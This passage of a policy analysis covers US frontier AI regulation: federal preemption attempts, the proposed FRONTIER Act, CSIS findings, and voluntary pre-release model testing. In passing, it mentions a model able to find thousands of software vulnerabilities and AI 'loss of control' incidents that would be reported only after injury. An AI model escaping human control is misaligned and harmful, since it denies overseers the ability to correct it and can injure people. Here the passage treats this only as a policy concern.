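An earlier administration plan, published in July 2025, also recommended that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work. The FCC can override state law only where Congress has given it that power. It mainly regulates communications such as broadcasting and telephone services, so it would struggle to justify overriding a requirement that companies report dangerous AI models to California's emergency office.

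So far the order has not stopped states from legislating. New York and Illinois have both enacted frontier AI laws since Trump issued it. The order could still have discouraged other states from trying or led legislators to settle for weaker bills, but those effects are harder to observe.

### Where federal legislation stands

Congress came closest to blocking the state laws in 2025, when it considered and then dropped a proposal in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act for a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI, but it would not have created a federal reporting system.

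The United States still had no federal framework for frontier AI in June 2026, when the CSIS analysis ends, and in November Newsom was urging Congress to act. The FRONTIER Act would set a 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's. If Congress passed it with an equally broad definition of an incident, Cal OES could probably designate it as an alternative to California's reporting rules, although a preemption clause would make that unnecessary.

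The administration has become somewhat more interested in safety. CSIS traces this to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly considered requiring a government review of the most capable models before release, then settled for the voluntary scheme. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation now has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. These tests may show officials what a model can do, but developers could still choose not to report what it does after release.

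CSIS argues that Congress should learn from the states instead of treating their laws as an obstacle. It found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest laws that resemble companies' existing practice had passed. That was a fair description in June, but the politics have since changed. For example, CSIS noted that the kill switch had lost support, but three months later Newsom asked his agencies how to require one.

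A federal law based on the states' current rules could therefore preserve their weaknesses. If Congress copied SB 53's definition of an incident and barred states from requiring more, developers across the country would have to report a loss of control only after it had injured someone. California could not fix this by amending its own law.
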